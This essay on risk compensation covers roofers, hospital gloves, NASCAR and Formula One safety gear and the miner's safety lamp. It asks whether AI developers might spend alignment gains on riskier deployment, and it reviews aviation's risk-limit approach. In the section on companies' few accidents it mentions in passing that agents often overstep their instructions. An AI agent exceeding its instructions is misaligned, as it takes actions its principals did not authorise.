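Most drivers on public roads choose their own speed and bear much of the danger themselves. At work, the person who responds to safety gear may be a roofer with little to gain from leaning over an edge, a racing driver whose career depends on going faster than rivals, or a mine owner who sends other people underground. Researchers have found signs of bolder behaviour in all three groups, but they have much less evidence about how much of the safety gain it offset.

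### Loggers and roofers

*The protective influence of logger's safety equipment* (1983) describes a postal survey of 1,200 loggers. Among those who used power saws, 27% reported a near-accident in the past year in which their protective clothing or a safety device on the saw had prevented harm. The gear clearly gave some protection, but this count can't show how many injuries it prevented, because some of the near-accidents may have happened only because the loggers felt protected.

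Suppose 100 loggers without gear would have 20 harmful accidents a year, and gear prevents the injury in 80% of them. If the loggers work as before, injuries fall by 16, from 20 to 4. If they become careless enough to have 27 such accidents, the gear prevents about 22 injuries, and that is the number a survey would show. But injuries have fallen only from 20 to about 5, a reduction of about 15, so carelessness has offset about 9% of the gain.

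Protective gear can also change how people work without making them feel safer. *The additional physical strain caused by safety equipment in logging work* (Klen and Louhevaara, 1978) reports treadmill tests of loggers' safety equipment, which could weigh about 3 kg more than ordinary work clothes and raised physical strain by 3% to 11%, judging by heart rate. A tired logger may make more mistakes, and a researcher comparing accident rates could wrongly attribute the resulting accidents to risk compensation.

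Roofing experiments get around some of these problems by watching what people do. Sogand Hasanzadeh, then at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues built a real section of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, inside a room where projected images made it seem 20 feet above a suburban street. According to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*, they recruited 33 students with at least a year of construction experience and taught them to lay shingles. There were three levels of protection:

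1. a hard hat, gloves and knee pads;
2. the same gear plus a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who falls;
3. all of that plus a guardrail along the edge.

When the students had more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could fall. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, reports that risky behaviour increased by up to 55%. Hasanzadeh's dissertation, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), also reports more near-misses. The guardrail, which prevents a fall, changed the students' behaviour more than the fall-arrest system, which only makes a fall less harmful. Similarly, Oslo's taxi drivers followed other vehicles more closely when they had antilock brakes, but not when they had airbags.

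The dissertation concludes that risk compensation can cancel the safety benefit of such gear, but the 55% figure doesn't show that it did so here. If the danger of a serious fall rises in proportion to risky behaviour, a 55% increase in that behaviour would cancel the benefit only if the gear prevented less than about 35% of such falls. If the gear prevented 90% of them, the increase would cancel only 6% of the benefit.

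ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* points out that risk compensation is a theory about what a person does after coming to feel safer, so the best test compares the same people under different conditions. Purdue University describes the experiment as having separate groups with different gear, but *Presence, Mixed Reality, and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Hasanzadeh, Polys and de la Garza, 2020) reports that each person worked under all three conditions. Differences between cautious and reckless people therefore can't explain the result. However, people who work with no guardrail and then with one may guess what the researchers are looking for.

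Students also couldn't fall off this roof, and they may explore an edge more freely when they know it is harmless. That doesn't explain the difference between the three levels of protection, because the roof was equally harmless at each. An experienced roofer might also have settled habits that a new guardrail would barely change. The dissertation found the strongest response among people who tolerate risk well and seek out excitement, so the size of the effect in a real crew would depend on its members.

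In a follow-up experiment, Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022) tested whether pressure makes risk compensation worse. In *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers' decision dynamics under time pressure*, people did a simulated electrical job while hurried and mentally overloaded. They missed hazards, made riskier decisions and, in the researchers' interpretation, relied too much on their protective gear. But everyone had the gear throughout, and hurried people make more mistakes with or without protection, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra risk was due to the gear.

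Sometimes one safe habit leads to another. De la Garza and colleagues describe a study of pizza-delivery drivers at two stores, where the goal was to come to a complete stop at junctions at least 80% of the time. Drivers at one store helped set the goal, while managers imposed it at the other. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who chose to wear masks outdoors also kept further away from others than people without masks. The mask study is weak evidence that one habit caused the other, because cautious people may do both. The pizza study is better evidence, but with only two stores, some other difference between them could explain the result.

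### Gloves and hand washing

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands even when they wear gloves, because germs can get through or around gloves and dirty hands can contaminate them as they go on. *The dirty hand in the latex glove* (Besser, 2011) reports 249 hours of observation in 15 hospitals in England and Wales. When staff should have cleaned their hands, they did so 41.4% of the time with gloves and 50.0% of the time without. After adjustment for the ward, the type of worker and the riskiness of the contact, the odds of cleaning were 35% lower with gloves.

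The difference is fairly small compared with the protection gloves might give. Staff didn't clean their hands on 58.6% of occasions with gloves and 50% without, a relative increase of 17%. If gloves stopped more than about 15% of the germs that would otherwise pass from uncleaned hands, patients would still be better off. But they would be worse off if staff wore the same gloves from one patient to the next.

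Gloves may also have been more common in busier or messier jobs, and the adjustments may not have fully removed that difference. A better test is to change the rule about gloves and see what happens.

The university hospital in Bern used to require staff to wear gloves with patients who carried drug-resistant bacteria. *Improved hand hygiene compliance after eliminating mandatory glove use* (Cusini, Nydegger and colleagues, 2013) found that hand cleaning with these patients rose from 51.9% to 85.4% after the hospital dropped the rule. The hospital was also training its staff, and hand cleaning rose by 17.5 percentage points hospital-wide. Subtracting that leaves about 16 points that the end of the glove rule might explain.

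A Canadian hospital tried the opposite change in its newborn intensive care unit. Staff worked as usual for six months, then had to wear gloves for every contact for another six. *GloveCare* (Khan, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) reports that hand cleaning before touching a baby fell from 87% to 79%. The study covered only one unit, and everyone went through the two periods in the same order, so something else that changed during the year could have caused the fall.

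The Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them, could affect both studies. Nurses who see an observer probably clean their hands more often than usual. That inflates the figures for both periods, but it would explain the difference between them only if staff were more aware of the observers in one period than in the other.

The largest randomised trial seems to contradict these results. *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (2013) compared intensive care units in 20 American hospitals. Staff in some units had to wear gloves and gowns for every patient contact. They cleaned their hands on 78.3% of exits from a patient's room, compared with 62.9% in the other units. They also entered rooms less often, 4.28 times an hour instead of 5.24, so the gear reduced contact with patients. Even so, the rate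 at which patients picked up either of two resistant bacteria did not differ significantly between the two groups of units.

Much of the contradiction disappears if hand cleaning before contact and afterwards are separate habits. In Bern, cleaning before patient contact rose from 32.3% to 76.7% when the glove rule ended, but cleaning afterwards stayed at about 94%. *Gloves use and possible barriers* (Imhof, Chaberny and Schock, 2021) found that staff in a Leipzig hospital disinfected their hands 18.6% of the time before using gloves and 65% of the time after. The American figures are for people leaving the room. Gloves may therefore discourage cleaning before contact but have no effect on cleaning afterwards, or encourage it.

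Cleaning hands beforehand mainly protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards also protects the worker. If gloves make staff less careful, the patient bears most of the added risk. But staff may skip cleaning for reasons other than feeling safe. Gloves are hard to pull onto damp hands, and a nurse in a hurry may see a fresh glove as a substitute for a clean hand.

Training can change how workers respond to safety gear. *Pathogenesis-Targeted Preventive Strategies for Multidrug Resistant Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* describes two trials by the same research group in which staff wore gloves with every patient. Hand cleaning fell in the first trial. It rose in the second, three years later, after an intensive education campaign and with gloves that contained a skin moisturiser.

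### Back belts and heavier loads

Workers who lift boxes sometimes wear a wide elastic belt to support the back. Pinnacol's *Do back belts prevent overexertion back injuries*, a page from an American insurer, cites a 1988 study in which people wearing a belt increased the weight they lifted by 19%. Harvard Health's *Back belts don't replace the need to lift correctly* reports a concern from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that some workers think they can lift heavier things with a belt on.

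Back belts do not seem to reduce injuries in practice. NIOSH followed shop workers who moved goods. Those who wore belts nearly every day made about as many claims for back injuries over two years as those who rarely or never wore them (Relias Media, *CDC says no evidence that back belts reduce injury*).

Taken together, the two results do not show that heavier lifting offset the whole benefit of the belts. There is little evidence that belts would have protected people who kept lifting as before, so there may have been no benefit to offset. Shop workers also have limited freedom to lift more, because someone else decides how heavy the boxes are. Finally, workers chose whether to wear a belt, and those with sore backs may have been more likely to wear one, which could have hidden a real benefit.

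If a belt does nothing, a worker who lifts 19% more while wearing it is making a mistake. But a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame whose motors help with lifting, is meant to make the wearer stronger, so lifting more is the purpose of the device, much as deploying a model more widely is part of the purpose of making it more useful. A study of exoskeletons would have to separate the heavier loads that the motors can safely support from those that workers take on because they feel protected.

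### Racing drivers

A racing driver has far more to gain from risk than a roofer or a nurse. Someone with a 30-minute commute who drives 1% faster saves 18 seconds. In a 500-mile race at an average of 150 miles an hour, a driver who is 1% faster than an equal rival finishes about two minutes ahead, which is more than three laps of a 1.5-mile track. A much smaller advantage is enough to win. Racing drivers therefore almost always have a reason to go faster if it becomes safer, and they never reach the performance limit as an airline does. If everyone goes 1% faster, nobody gains a place, as in the models of rival developers.

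Comparisons are also easier in NASCAR, the main American stock car series, than on public roads. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory and the drivers are all highly skilled. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he and Todd Nesbit could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

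In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993 and found that professional drivers had more accidents but fewer injuries as their cars became safer. The extra accidents therefore offset only part of the safety gain.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later change, the head-and-neck restraint. In a crash, seat belts stop a driver's body while the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. The restraint makes the head and body move together. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track after NASCAR made the restraint compulsory. They also found more danger to spectators and to the pit crews who service the cars, neither of whom the restraint protects. Peltzman had predicted the same effect for pedestrians, and the evidence for it is clearer here than in any of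 the seat belt studies.

It is hard to be sure that the restraint was responsible, because drivers may also have been responding to softer walls. According to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, the series required the device in 2001, and tracks began replacing their concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002. As with the federal car rules that Peltzman studied, there was also no comparison group without the restraint.

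A third study, by Andrew Maness, covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) quotes his estimate that recklessness rose by up to 3.8% when driver safety improved by 10%. If that means a 10% lower chance of injury in each crash and 3.8% more crashes, injuries would fall by 6.6% instead of 10%, so the extra crashes would offset 34% of the expected reduction. Maness also attributed a 3.6% rise in wrecked cars to the restraint, the new walls and a safer car design together.

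These accident figures are more credible because they match what people in the sport noticed. Econlib quotes a team president who complained that drivers had an "undeserved complacency" and were making riskier moves, though he was not neutral, since his cars had just been in several crashes. The same report said that NASCAR's top three series had gone five years without a death, so drivers may well have become bolder and still been much safer than before.

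The evidence from Formula One is less encouraging. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average. The recklessness would therefore have offset about 100% of the safety benefit. The response was larger when the analysis was limited to a driver's chance of dying once an accident had happened.

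Those 11 seasons had only about 120 championship races, so a few more or fewer deaths could change the estimate substantially. The cars were also getting much faster. In 1966, Formula One doubled the maximum size of most engines from 1.5 to 3 litres. A study of recklessness has to separate the risks drivers chose from the extra speed that came from rule changes and engineering, which is hard with so few races.

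Researchers also tend to publish surprising results more readily than dull ones, and a finding that a safety device made people reckless attracts more attention than a finding that it worked as expected. Economists turned to racing partly because they had struggled to find risk compensation on ordinary roads. The NASCAR results are less vulnerable to publication bias than a single striking experiment would be, because Maness found an effect in different years from those Sobel and Nesbit studied. The glove studies are also less vulnerable, because they include results in both directions. Of the three, the roofing result most needs independent repetition.

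### Employers and the miner's lamp

Employers decide which jobs to take on and how fast to do them, so they can respond to safety measures even if their workers don't. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, found that more safety inspections led to higher death rates in major American industries in the 1990s. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, which could make inspections look harmful even if they weren't. To avoid this problem, Klick and Stratmann used an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of inspections but should have no other effect on deaths.

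Klick and Stratmann concluded that safety measures had led workers to take more risks, but they measured deaths rather than behaviour. Managers might instead have responded by speeding up the work, or the instrument might have failed to remove the effect of inspectors choosing dangerous places. Only evidence from inside the workplaces could tell these explanations apart.

In the older case of the miner's safety lamp, the employer's response is easier to see. Coal seams release methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle flame could make it explode. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 people in 1812. Three years later, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson separately developed lamps that could burn in firedamp without setting off an explosion. Davy surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which let air in but cooled the burning gas before it could ignite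 the gas outside.

The often repeated story that the lamp killed more miners than it saved goes back to a House of Commons committee. In 1835 the committee reported that 447 people had died in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it. It attributed the increase to much higher coal production and to owners using the lamp to work seams they had previously avoided because of gas.

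The committee's evidence therefore supports the claim that the lamp opened more dangerous seams, but it does not show that mining became more dangerous per ton of coal. The historian Michael Flinn estimated that the region produced about 4.5 million tons in 1800, 5.4 million in 1815 and 6.9 million in 1830. On those figures, output was about 30% higher in the middle of the second period than in the middle of the first. Deaths rose by only 20%, so deaths per ton fell by about 8%.

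Whether the lamp backfired can depend on which of these two measures is used. Suppose it would have cut deaths by 40% if owners had kept to the same seams and the same output. The offset would then be about 150% measured by total deaths (more than 100%, so a backfire), but about 80% measured by deaths per ton. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many lives the lamp would have saved in the old seams. The death counts are also uncertain, because Britain had no permanent system of mine inspectors to collect them until 1850.

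Faults in the lamp caused some of the deaths. A strong draught could blow the flame through Davy's gauze, and a damaged gauze gave little protection. Owners and miners who trusted the lamp in those conditions had a false sense of security, unlike an owner who understood the danger and still thought the coal was worth the risk.

Of the three groups, mine owners are the most like AI companies. A roofer mostly responds to gear that someone else has provided, and gains little by leaning further over the edge. A racing driver has rivals, like an AI company, but is the first to suffer in a crash. Mine owners also had rivals, but they chose where to use the safety lamp, earned more from every seam it made workable, and left most of the danger to other people. The lamp also made new work possible, just as a company can sell a better-behaved model for jobs it would not have trusted to the previous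 one. In much the same way, Anthropic's classifiers made it possible to release Fable 5 to the public.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. Miners worked for the owner and knew that the pit could explode, although many had little choice about going down. An AI company can endanger people who have never used its models. A mine owner also lost coal, equipment and months of production in an explosion, and could usually tell which pit had failed. If someone uses a model to commit fraud or break into a computer, the company that made it may lose very little and may never find out.

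## When people compensate, and whether AI developers fit the pattern

Estimates of the offset range from close to zero in some seat belt studies to about 100% in a study of Formula One. To guess where AI developers might fall in that range, we need to know why people compensate in some cases and not in others. The simplest answer is Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, according to which people always compensate almost completely in the long run. Many researchers have rejected the theory, but the debate has produced a more useful list of conditions under which people compensate.

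### Wilde's thermostat

Wilde explains his theory in *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the ILO's encyclopaedia of workplace safety. He imagines a new cigarette that is half as deadly as existing ones. If only concern for their health limits how much people smoke, smokers will smoke twice as much and face the same risk as before. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so deaths from smoking will rise. But people will accept only so much total risk to their health, so Wilde expects them to cut down on other unhealthy habits they enjoy less, keeping the total death rate from all unhealthy habits about the same.

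Wilde calls the amount of danger people accept their target level of risk. They need not enjoy danger. The target is the level at which they think the benefits of an activity, such as arriving sooner, best outweigh its costs. On the roads, the theory describes a loop:

1. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with their target.
2. If the risk seems too low, they drive faster, less carefully or more often. If it seems too high, they take more care.
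3. Everything drivers do over a year adds up to that year's accidents.
4. After a delay, drivers notice whether accidents have become more or less common, which changes the risk they perceive.

Wilde compares this to a thermostat. A slow thermometer makes the temperature in a house swing up and down but doesn't change the average. The average changes only with a new setting, or if the thermometer always reads too high or too low, which corresponds to people who consistently misjudge the risk. Better brakes and wider roads don't change the setting, so he expects their benefits to fade. He expects lasting benefits only from measures that make people want to be safer, such as rewards for avoiding accidents.

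His best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched to driving on the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This shows that drivers respond to perceived danger, but almost any theory would predict extra care in the first months after such a change. A Finnish experiment is more relevant. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly chosen road and compared it with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the researchers found no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre.

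### Can anything count against the theory?

Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, summarises an objection to Wilde's theory that the road safety researcher Rune Elvik raised in 2004. If accidents stay at the same level after a safety measure, the theory has predicted correctly, but if they fall, its defenders can say that the target level of risk must have changed. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, adds that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their targets, or how researchers could measure them. Wilde's defenders could answer this by predicting changes in the target in advance. For example, Wilde believes that high unemployment lowers it.

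When the theory does make a definite prediction, the prediction fits the evidence poorly. Wilde holds that drivers keep their risk per hour constant. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans points out that Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988. Deaths per hour could have stayed the same only if average speeds had risen more than tenfold. Evans also notes that driving through a junction is far more dangerous than driving between junctions, and that drivers can do little to even out the risk, though most must know about the difference.

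Wilde replies that deaths per head of population have not trended downward, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But deaths per head also depend on how much people travel. As cars became cheaper and people richer, more travel could have kept that rate up without anyone having a target level of risk. Still, Wilde is right that the choice of measure matters, as it did for the miner's lamp.

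Other critics accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams complained in 1998 that he cited a claim that aggressive driving cancelled the benefit of airbags, but not the many studies in which airbags reduced drivers' deaths. Barry Pless had a similar dispute with him in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), where the two sides also argued about whether making one stretch of road safer simply moves accidents to another. By 2016, Pless was calling the theory "a dead horse that no longer needs to be beaten".

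### What the general reviews found

*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) proposed abandoning the idea of risk compensation. Some officials had worried that people in face masks would wash their hands less. The paper examined systematic reviews of four other measures that critics had accused of encouraging risk: sports helmets, male circumcision to prevent HIV, drugs that prevent HIV (known as PrEP), and vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence of compensation. People who had the HPV vaccine were less likely to have unprotected sex than people who had not.

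The evidence on PrEP is weaker than it looks. Trial participants who received the drug had 14% more bacterial sexually transmitted infections than the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% fewer to 34% more. This interval rules out only a large increase. Placebo trials can also miss risk compensation because participants don't know whether their pill protects them, so both groups may take the same extra risks.

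Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials of masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them, and in two trials people with masks reported washing their hands more. But participants in some trials also received soap or sanitiser with their masks, none of the trials was designed to test risk compensation, and none measured whether people kept their distance.

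*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of risk compensation among cyclists who wear helmets. Eighteen did not support it, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten, helmet wearers rode more safely. A count of studies doesn't measure the size of any effect, and cautious cyclists may be more likely to wear helmets.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, avoided that second problem by giving people either a helmet or a baseball cap and telling them it was just there to hold an eye tracker. The helmet group took more risks in laboratory tasks, although a helmet offered no protection in them. If the result holds up outside the laboratory, a feeling of safety may extend to risks that the equipment doesn't reduce. This result is hard to fit into Peltzman's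 theory, in which people take extra risks because the equipment has made those risks less dangerous.

The reviews are good evidence that complete compensation is rare, but weaker evidence about small or partial effects. Mantzari and colleagues did not rule out such effects, and they accepted that driving remains contested. Most of the reviews' examples, such as bicycle helmets, also protect people without making them better at what they are doing, whereas RLHF makes a model more useful.

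### The spike and the slow response

Defenders of risk compensation often ask what would happen if cars became more dangerous. FEE's *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017) gives the example of car makers replacing the airbag with a six-inch dagger pointed at the driver's chest, which would surely make drivers leave more space. Adams makes the same point in *risk compensation* with rock climbers, who try moves when roped that they would not try without a rope.

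Evans accepts that people would drive a car full of dynamite very carefully, but thinks this is little evidence about normal driving. If the chance of dying on a trip to the shops is one in ten million, a seat belt that halves it removes a danger of one in 20 million, which no driver could feel. A spike that made every minor bump fatal would raise the danger a thousandfold for a driver who had one such bump in 10,000 trips. The thought experiment shows that people respond to large, obvious changes in risk, but not that they respond to small ones.

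Wilde argues that studies that find no compensation may have ended too soon. Drivers need time to learn that a measure has made them safer, so an early benefit could later disappear. This is a reasonable warning about short studies, but the benefit of American seat belt laws seems to have grown over several years, and the results for antilock brakes improved as newer data came in. Unless Wilde's defenders say how long the adjustment should take, they can dismiss any study that finds no compensation as too short.

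Several researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review study looking at whether evidence suggests face coverings* thought the mask article had gone too far in dismissing risk compensation. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist, suggested the lack of evidence might mean that nobody had seriously looked for it. Susan Michie, a psychologist, thought dismissing the idea was "as potentially dangerous as assuming that it will occur", and wanted researchers to find out who compensates and in what circumstances.

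### Four conditions for compensation

James Hedlund had proposed an answer to Michie's question 20 years earlier, in a lecture to injury prevention researchers. As Vrolix summarises it, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure unless it meets four conditions:

1. They notice it. Drivers feel better brakes through the pedal, but not a stronger beam inside the door.
2. It affects them, for example by making the task easier or by making them feel safer.
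3. They have a motive to change their behaviour.
4. They are free to change it. Drivers usually are, because the police do not enforce most traffic laws strictly.

Elvik proposed a similar list but added that people are more likely to compensate if they were already taking extra care because of the danger. Drivers who slow down for a narrow road, for example, will speed up once it is wider, but drivers who never slowed down have no extra caution to give up.

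The fourth condition may explain some of the disagreement about Wilde's theory. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggested that people fail to restore their old level of risk when the setting gives them no way to do so. In their simulation, which did give people a way, some driving behaviours changed by more than enough to cancel the safety gain. However, nobody can get hurt in a simulation, so the size of the response may differ on real roads.

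These conditions are more useful for ruling out compensation than for predicting its size. Motorcyclists with antilock brakes appear to meet all four, yet they seem to have kept most of the benefit. Racing drivers responded to a head-and-neck restraint that helps only once they have crashed, although Evans had found no measurable response to that kind of protection on ordinary roads. Racing may be different because death was a real possibility for the drivers and a little more speed mattered a great deal. By Evans's figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had a death rate per mile about 1,400 times that of ordinary drivers.

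### Do AI developers meet them?

Developers clearly notice when their models behave better, since Anthropic and OpenAI test each leading model and publish comparisons with earlier ones. They notice everyday usefulness most easily, while resistance to a skilled attacker shows up only if someone tests for it.

It is also well established that alignment methods affect developers, because RLHF helped turn raw models into products that people wanted. It is conjecture that these methods make company leaders less worried about a catastrophe. Anthropic's confidence in releasing Fable 5 was about misuse and came from classifiers rather than alignment training.

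Developers also clearly have a motive, since they earn more from stronger models and wider use. But they would want to expand even without a safety gain. Elvik's addition matters because only a developer that was holding back for safety can relax. We know that Anthropic and OpenAI held back to some extent in 2026, but it is conjecture that they held back enough to make a large offset possible.

Finally, AI companies clearly have a lot of freedom. They decide what to build, when to release it and who can use it, while a roofer mostly works where the job requires. We can only guess how tightly governments or the companies' own policies would restrict them when a very valuable release was at stake.

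### Rivals, outsiders and a moving limit

AI developers also differ from most drivers in having rivals, a difference that road studies rarely test. Rivalry may increase the offset, though this is conjecture. The formal models suggest that it can, and racing drivers do seem to compensate more than ordinary ones, but no study has compared the same people with and without a rival.

Much of the harm from AI could fall on outsiders, and a company has little reason to become less careful in response to a safety gain that mostly benefits others. The same reasoning applies to masks. Flavio Toxvaerd, an economist quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a mask mainly protects other people. Someone who understands this has no reason to become less careful when wearing one.

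Suppose a company's earnings from one more unit of use are 10 minus the number of units already in use, so it would stop at 10 units if harm cost it nothing. Each unit causes harm worth 8, and a new method cuts this to 4.

| Share of the harm the company pays for | Use before and after | Total harm before and after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2, then 6 | 16, then 24 | 200% |
| Half | 6, then 8 | 48, then 32 | 33% |
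| A tenth | 9.2, then 9.6 | 74, then 38 | 4% |

The company that pays for only a tenth of the harm keeps nearly all of the safety gain, because it was already doing little to limit its risks. It also does the most harm, both before and after the safety improvement. So a small offset doesn't prove that a developer is careful. Any figure for the share that real AI companies would pay is a guess, and the share probably differs a lot between an accident that can be traced to a model and a fraud that nobody connects to one.

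The last difference is that the performance limit keeps moving. A driver with better brakes still has the same places to go and the same traffic in the way. AI companies find new uses for each generation of models, so a developer that has reached its limit this year may have room to expand next year. That much is clear, but we can only guess how much of the movement comes from alignment methods rather than from more computing power or better algorithms.

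The table compares all four cases. Judgements marked (c) are conjectural and the rest are firm.

| | Seat belts | Antilock brakes | Racing safety gear | Alignment methods that raise performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice it? | Yes | Mainly when braking hard | Yes | Yes, in tests and daily use |
| Does it affect them before an accident? | Slightly | Yes | Slightly (c) | Yes, the product works better |
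| What can they gain from more risk? | A little time | A little time, or extra trips | A place in the race | Revenue and market share |
| Are they free to take it? | Within traffic and the law | Within traffic and the law | Within the rules of the race | Mostly (c) |
| Do they have rivals? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who bears most of the harm? | People in the car | People in the car | The driver | Outsiders (c) |
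| Does the performance limit move? | Hardly (c) | Slightly (c) | Yes, as cars get faster | Yes, with each generation of models |
| How large is the offset? | Small or none in most later studies | Disputed, with little net change in fatal crashes | Partial in NASCAR, about 100% in one Formula One study | Unknown |

By these criteria, alignment methods are most like racing gear, except in who gets hurt. As with antilock brakes, the user can feel an improvement in performance. Alignment methods are least like seat belts, for which the evidence is best.

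### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies make decisions more deliberately than drivers, who choose a speed in a moment, largely out of habit. OpenAI's major releases go through committees, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish their reasons. This lets people ask whether a feeling of safety is supported by evidence, which should reduce the kind of unconscious effect that Gamble and Walker reported.

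But written decisions could also make compensation more exact. A company that writes down how much risk it will accept has something very like Wilde's target level of risk, and researchers can read it. The company may treat that level as a maximum and stay well below it. If it instead treats the level as an allowance to use up, risk homeostasis could describe the company better than it has ever described drivers. This is conjecture, because the published policies are too vague to show which is happening.

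AI companies also have few accidents to learn from. Wilde's loop depends on drivers noticing whether crashes have become more common. Companies can learn this way about frequent problems, such as agents that overstep their instructions, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened. This is a firm objection to applying risk homeostasis to catastrophic risk, because nothing would correct a company that had misjudged that risk. Risk compensation could still occur, since a company can respond to test results alone.

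A lack of accidents could make companies bolder even without a new safety method. Evans describes a theory by the psychologist Heikki Summala in which drivers aim for no risk at all. Each time they take a bend without trouble, they conclude that their speed was safe, so they gradually go faster until their margin for error is too small. A run of releases without a disaster might encourage developers in the same way. If so, some of what looks like risk compensation would have happened without the alignment method.

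Companies also face lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity after a single failure, whereas a driver who follows too closely usually faces no consequences. This gives a company a reason to keep a safety gain. However, Evans argues that a likely $20 fine does more to slow drivers down than a remote chance of being killed. This too is conjectural, but if companies are similar, their day-to-day restraint may come from the prospect of an embarrassing failure. A method that prevented embarrassing failures would then remove much of that restraint, even if it did nothing about rarer and worse ones.

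Road studies also average over huge numbers of drivers, while only a few companies build the most powerful models. The average can hide large differences. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used Israeli police records and linked safety systems to more speeding tickets only among drivers who were already prone to violations. Suppose five AI developers each cause 10 units of harm, and a new method halves the harm from each use. If four of them keep deployment the same and the fifth triples it, total harm falls from 50 to 35 instead of 25. The fifth developer alone offsets 40% of the expected reduction.

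## Ways to keep a safety gain from being used up

In the last example, nothing prevented the developer from tripling its deployment. Most proposed remedies would limit how much risk a developer may run or how far it may expand. Others act earlier, by changing which safety methods researchers work on or by giving developers more accurate information about the risk.

### Limits on risk, and how aviation uses one

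A limit on absolute risk caps the danger a system may pose, whatever other companies are doing. A test of added risk measures only the danger a new model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. This weaker test has some justification, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere, but it lets risk rise gradually. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, ten releases later the newest model can be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original even though every company passed the test.

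A fixed limit would stop that series somewhere. Developers could still use up a safety gain, but only until they reached the limit.

Aviation regulators applied such a limit when they deliberately traded safety for performance. Jets cruising above 29,000 feet used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically. According to SKYbrary's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)* (2025), the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, began a programme in 1982 to study whether 1,000 feet would be enough. Closer spacing lets more aircraft fly at the heights where they burn least fuel, but it is safe only if they measure and hold their height accurately. In effect, regulators let airlines use the safety benefit of good altimeters to fly aircraft closer together, as long as the risk of collision stayed below a target.

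The target is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Technical faults, such as altimeter errors, may account for no more than half of that. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains how analysts estimate the risk:

1. They measure how well aircraft hold their height, and calculate how often two passing aircraft would overlap in all three dimensions at once. This gives the technical risk.
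2. They collect reports of aircraft that strayed at least 300 feet from the expected height, usually because a pilot or controller made a mistake. Experts work out how many minutes each aircraft spent at the wrong level, or how many levels it crossed.
3. They multiply those minutes and crossings by the danger of each, which depends on how much traffic is nearby and which way it is flying. This gives the operational risk, which they add to the technical risk.

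The table gives estimates for 2025 from ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026) and *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025), and from *MID RVSM Safety Monitoring Activities* (2026) by MIDRMA, the Middle East's monitoring agency.

| Airspace | Estimated fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Target of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.92 | Met |
| Middle East | 0.93 | Met |
| Southeast Asia | 1.82 | Met |
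| Japan | 3.21 | Met |
| Pacific | 8.05 | Missed |
| North Atlantic | 22.0 | Missed |

In the Pacific, operational errors accounted for 99% of the estimated risk. The altimeters worked as intended, and judging the closer spacing by them alone would have missed nearly all of the danger.

Some of the low figures may be underestimates. MIDRMA complained of a "near absence" of reports about height errors from its member states, which reduced its confidence in the result. A region looks safer when it reports fewer mistakes, and an AI company that had to stay under a limit would have the same incentive not to search thoroughly for its own.

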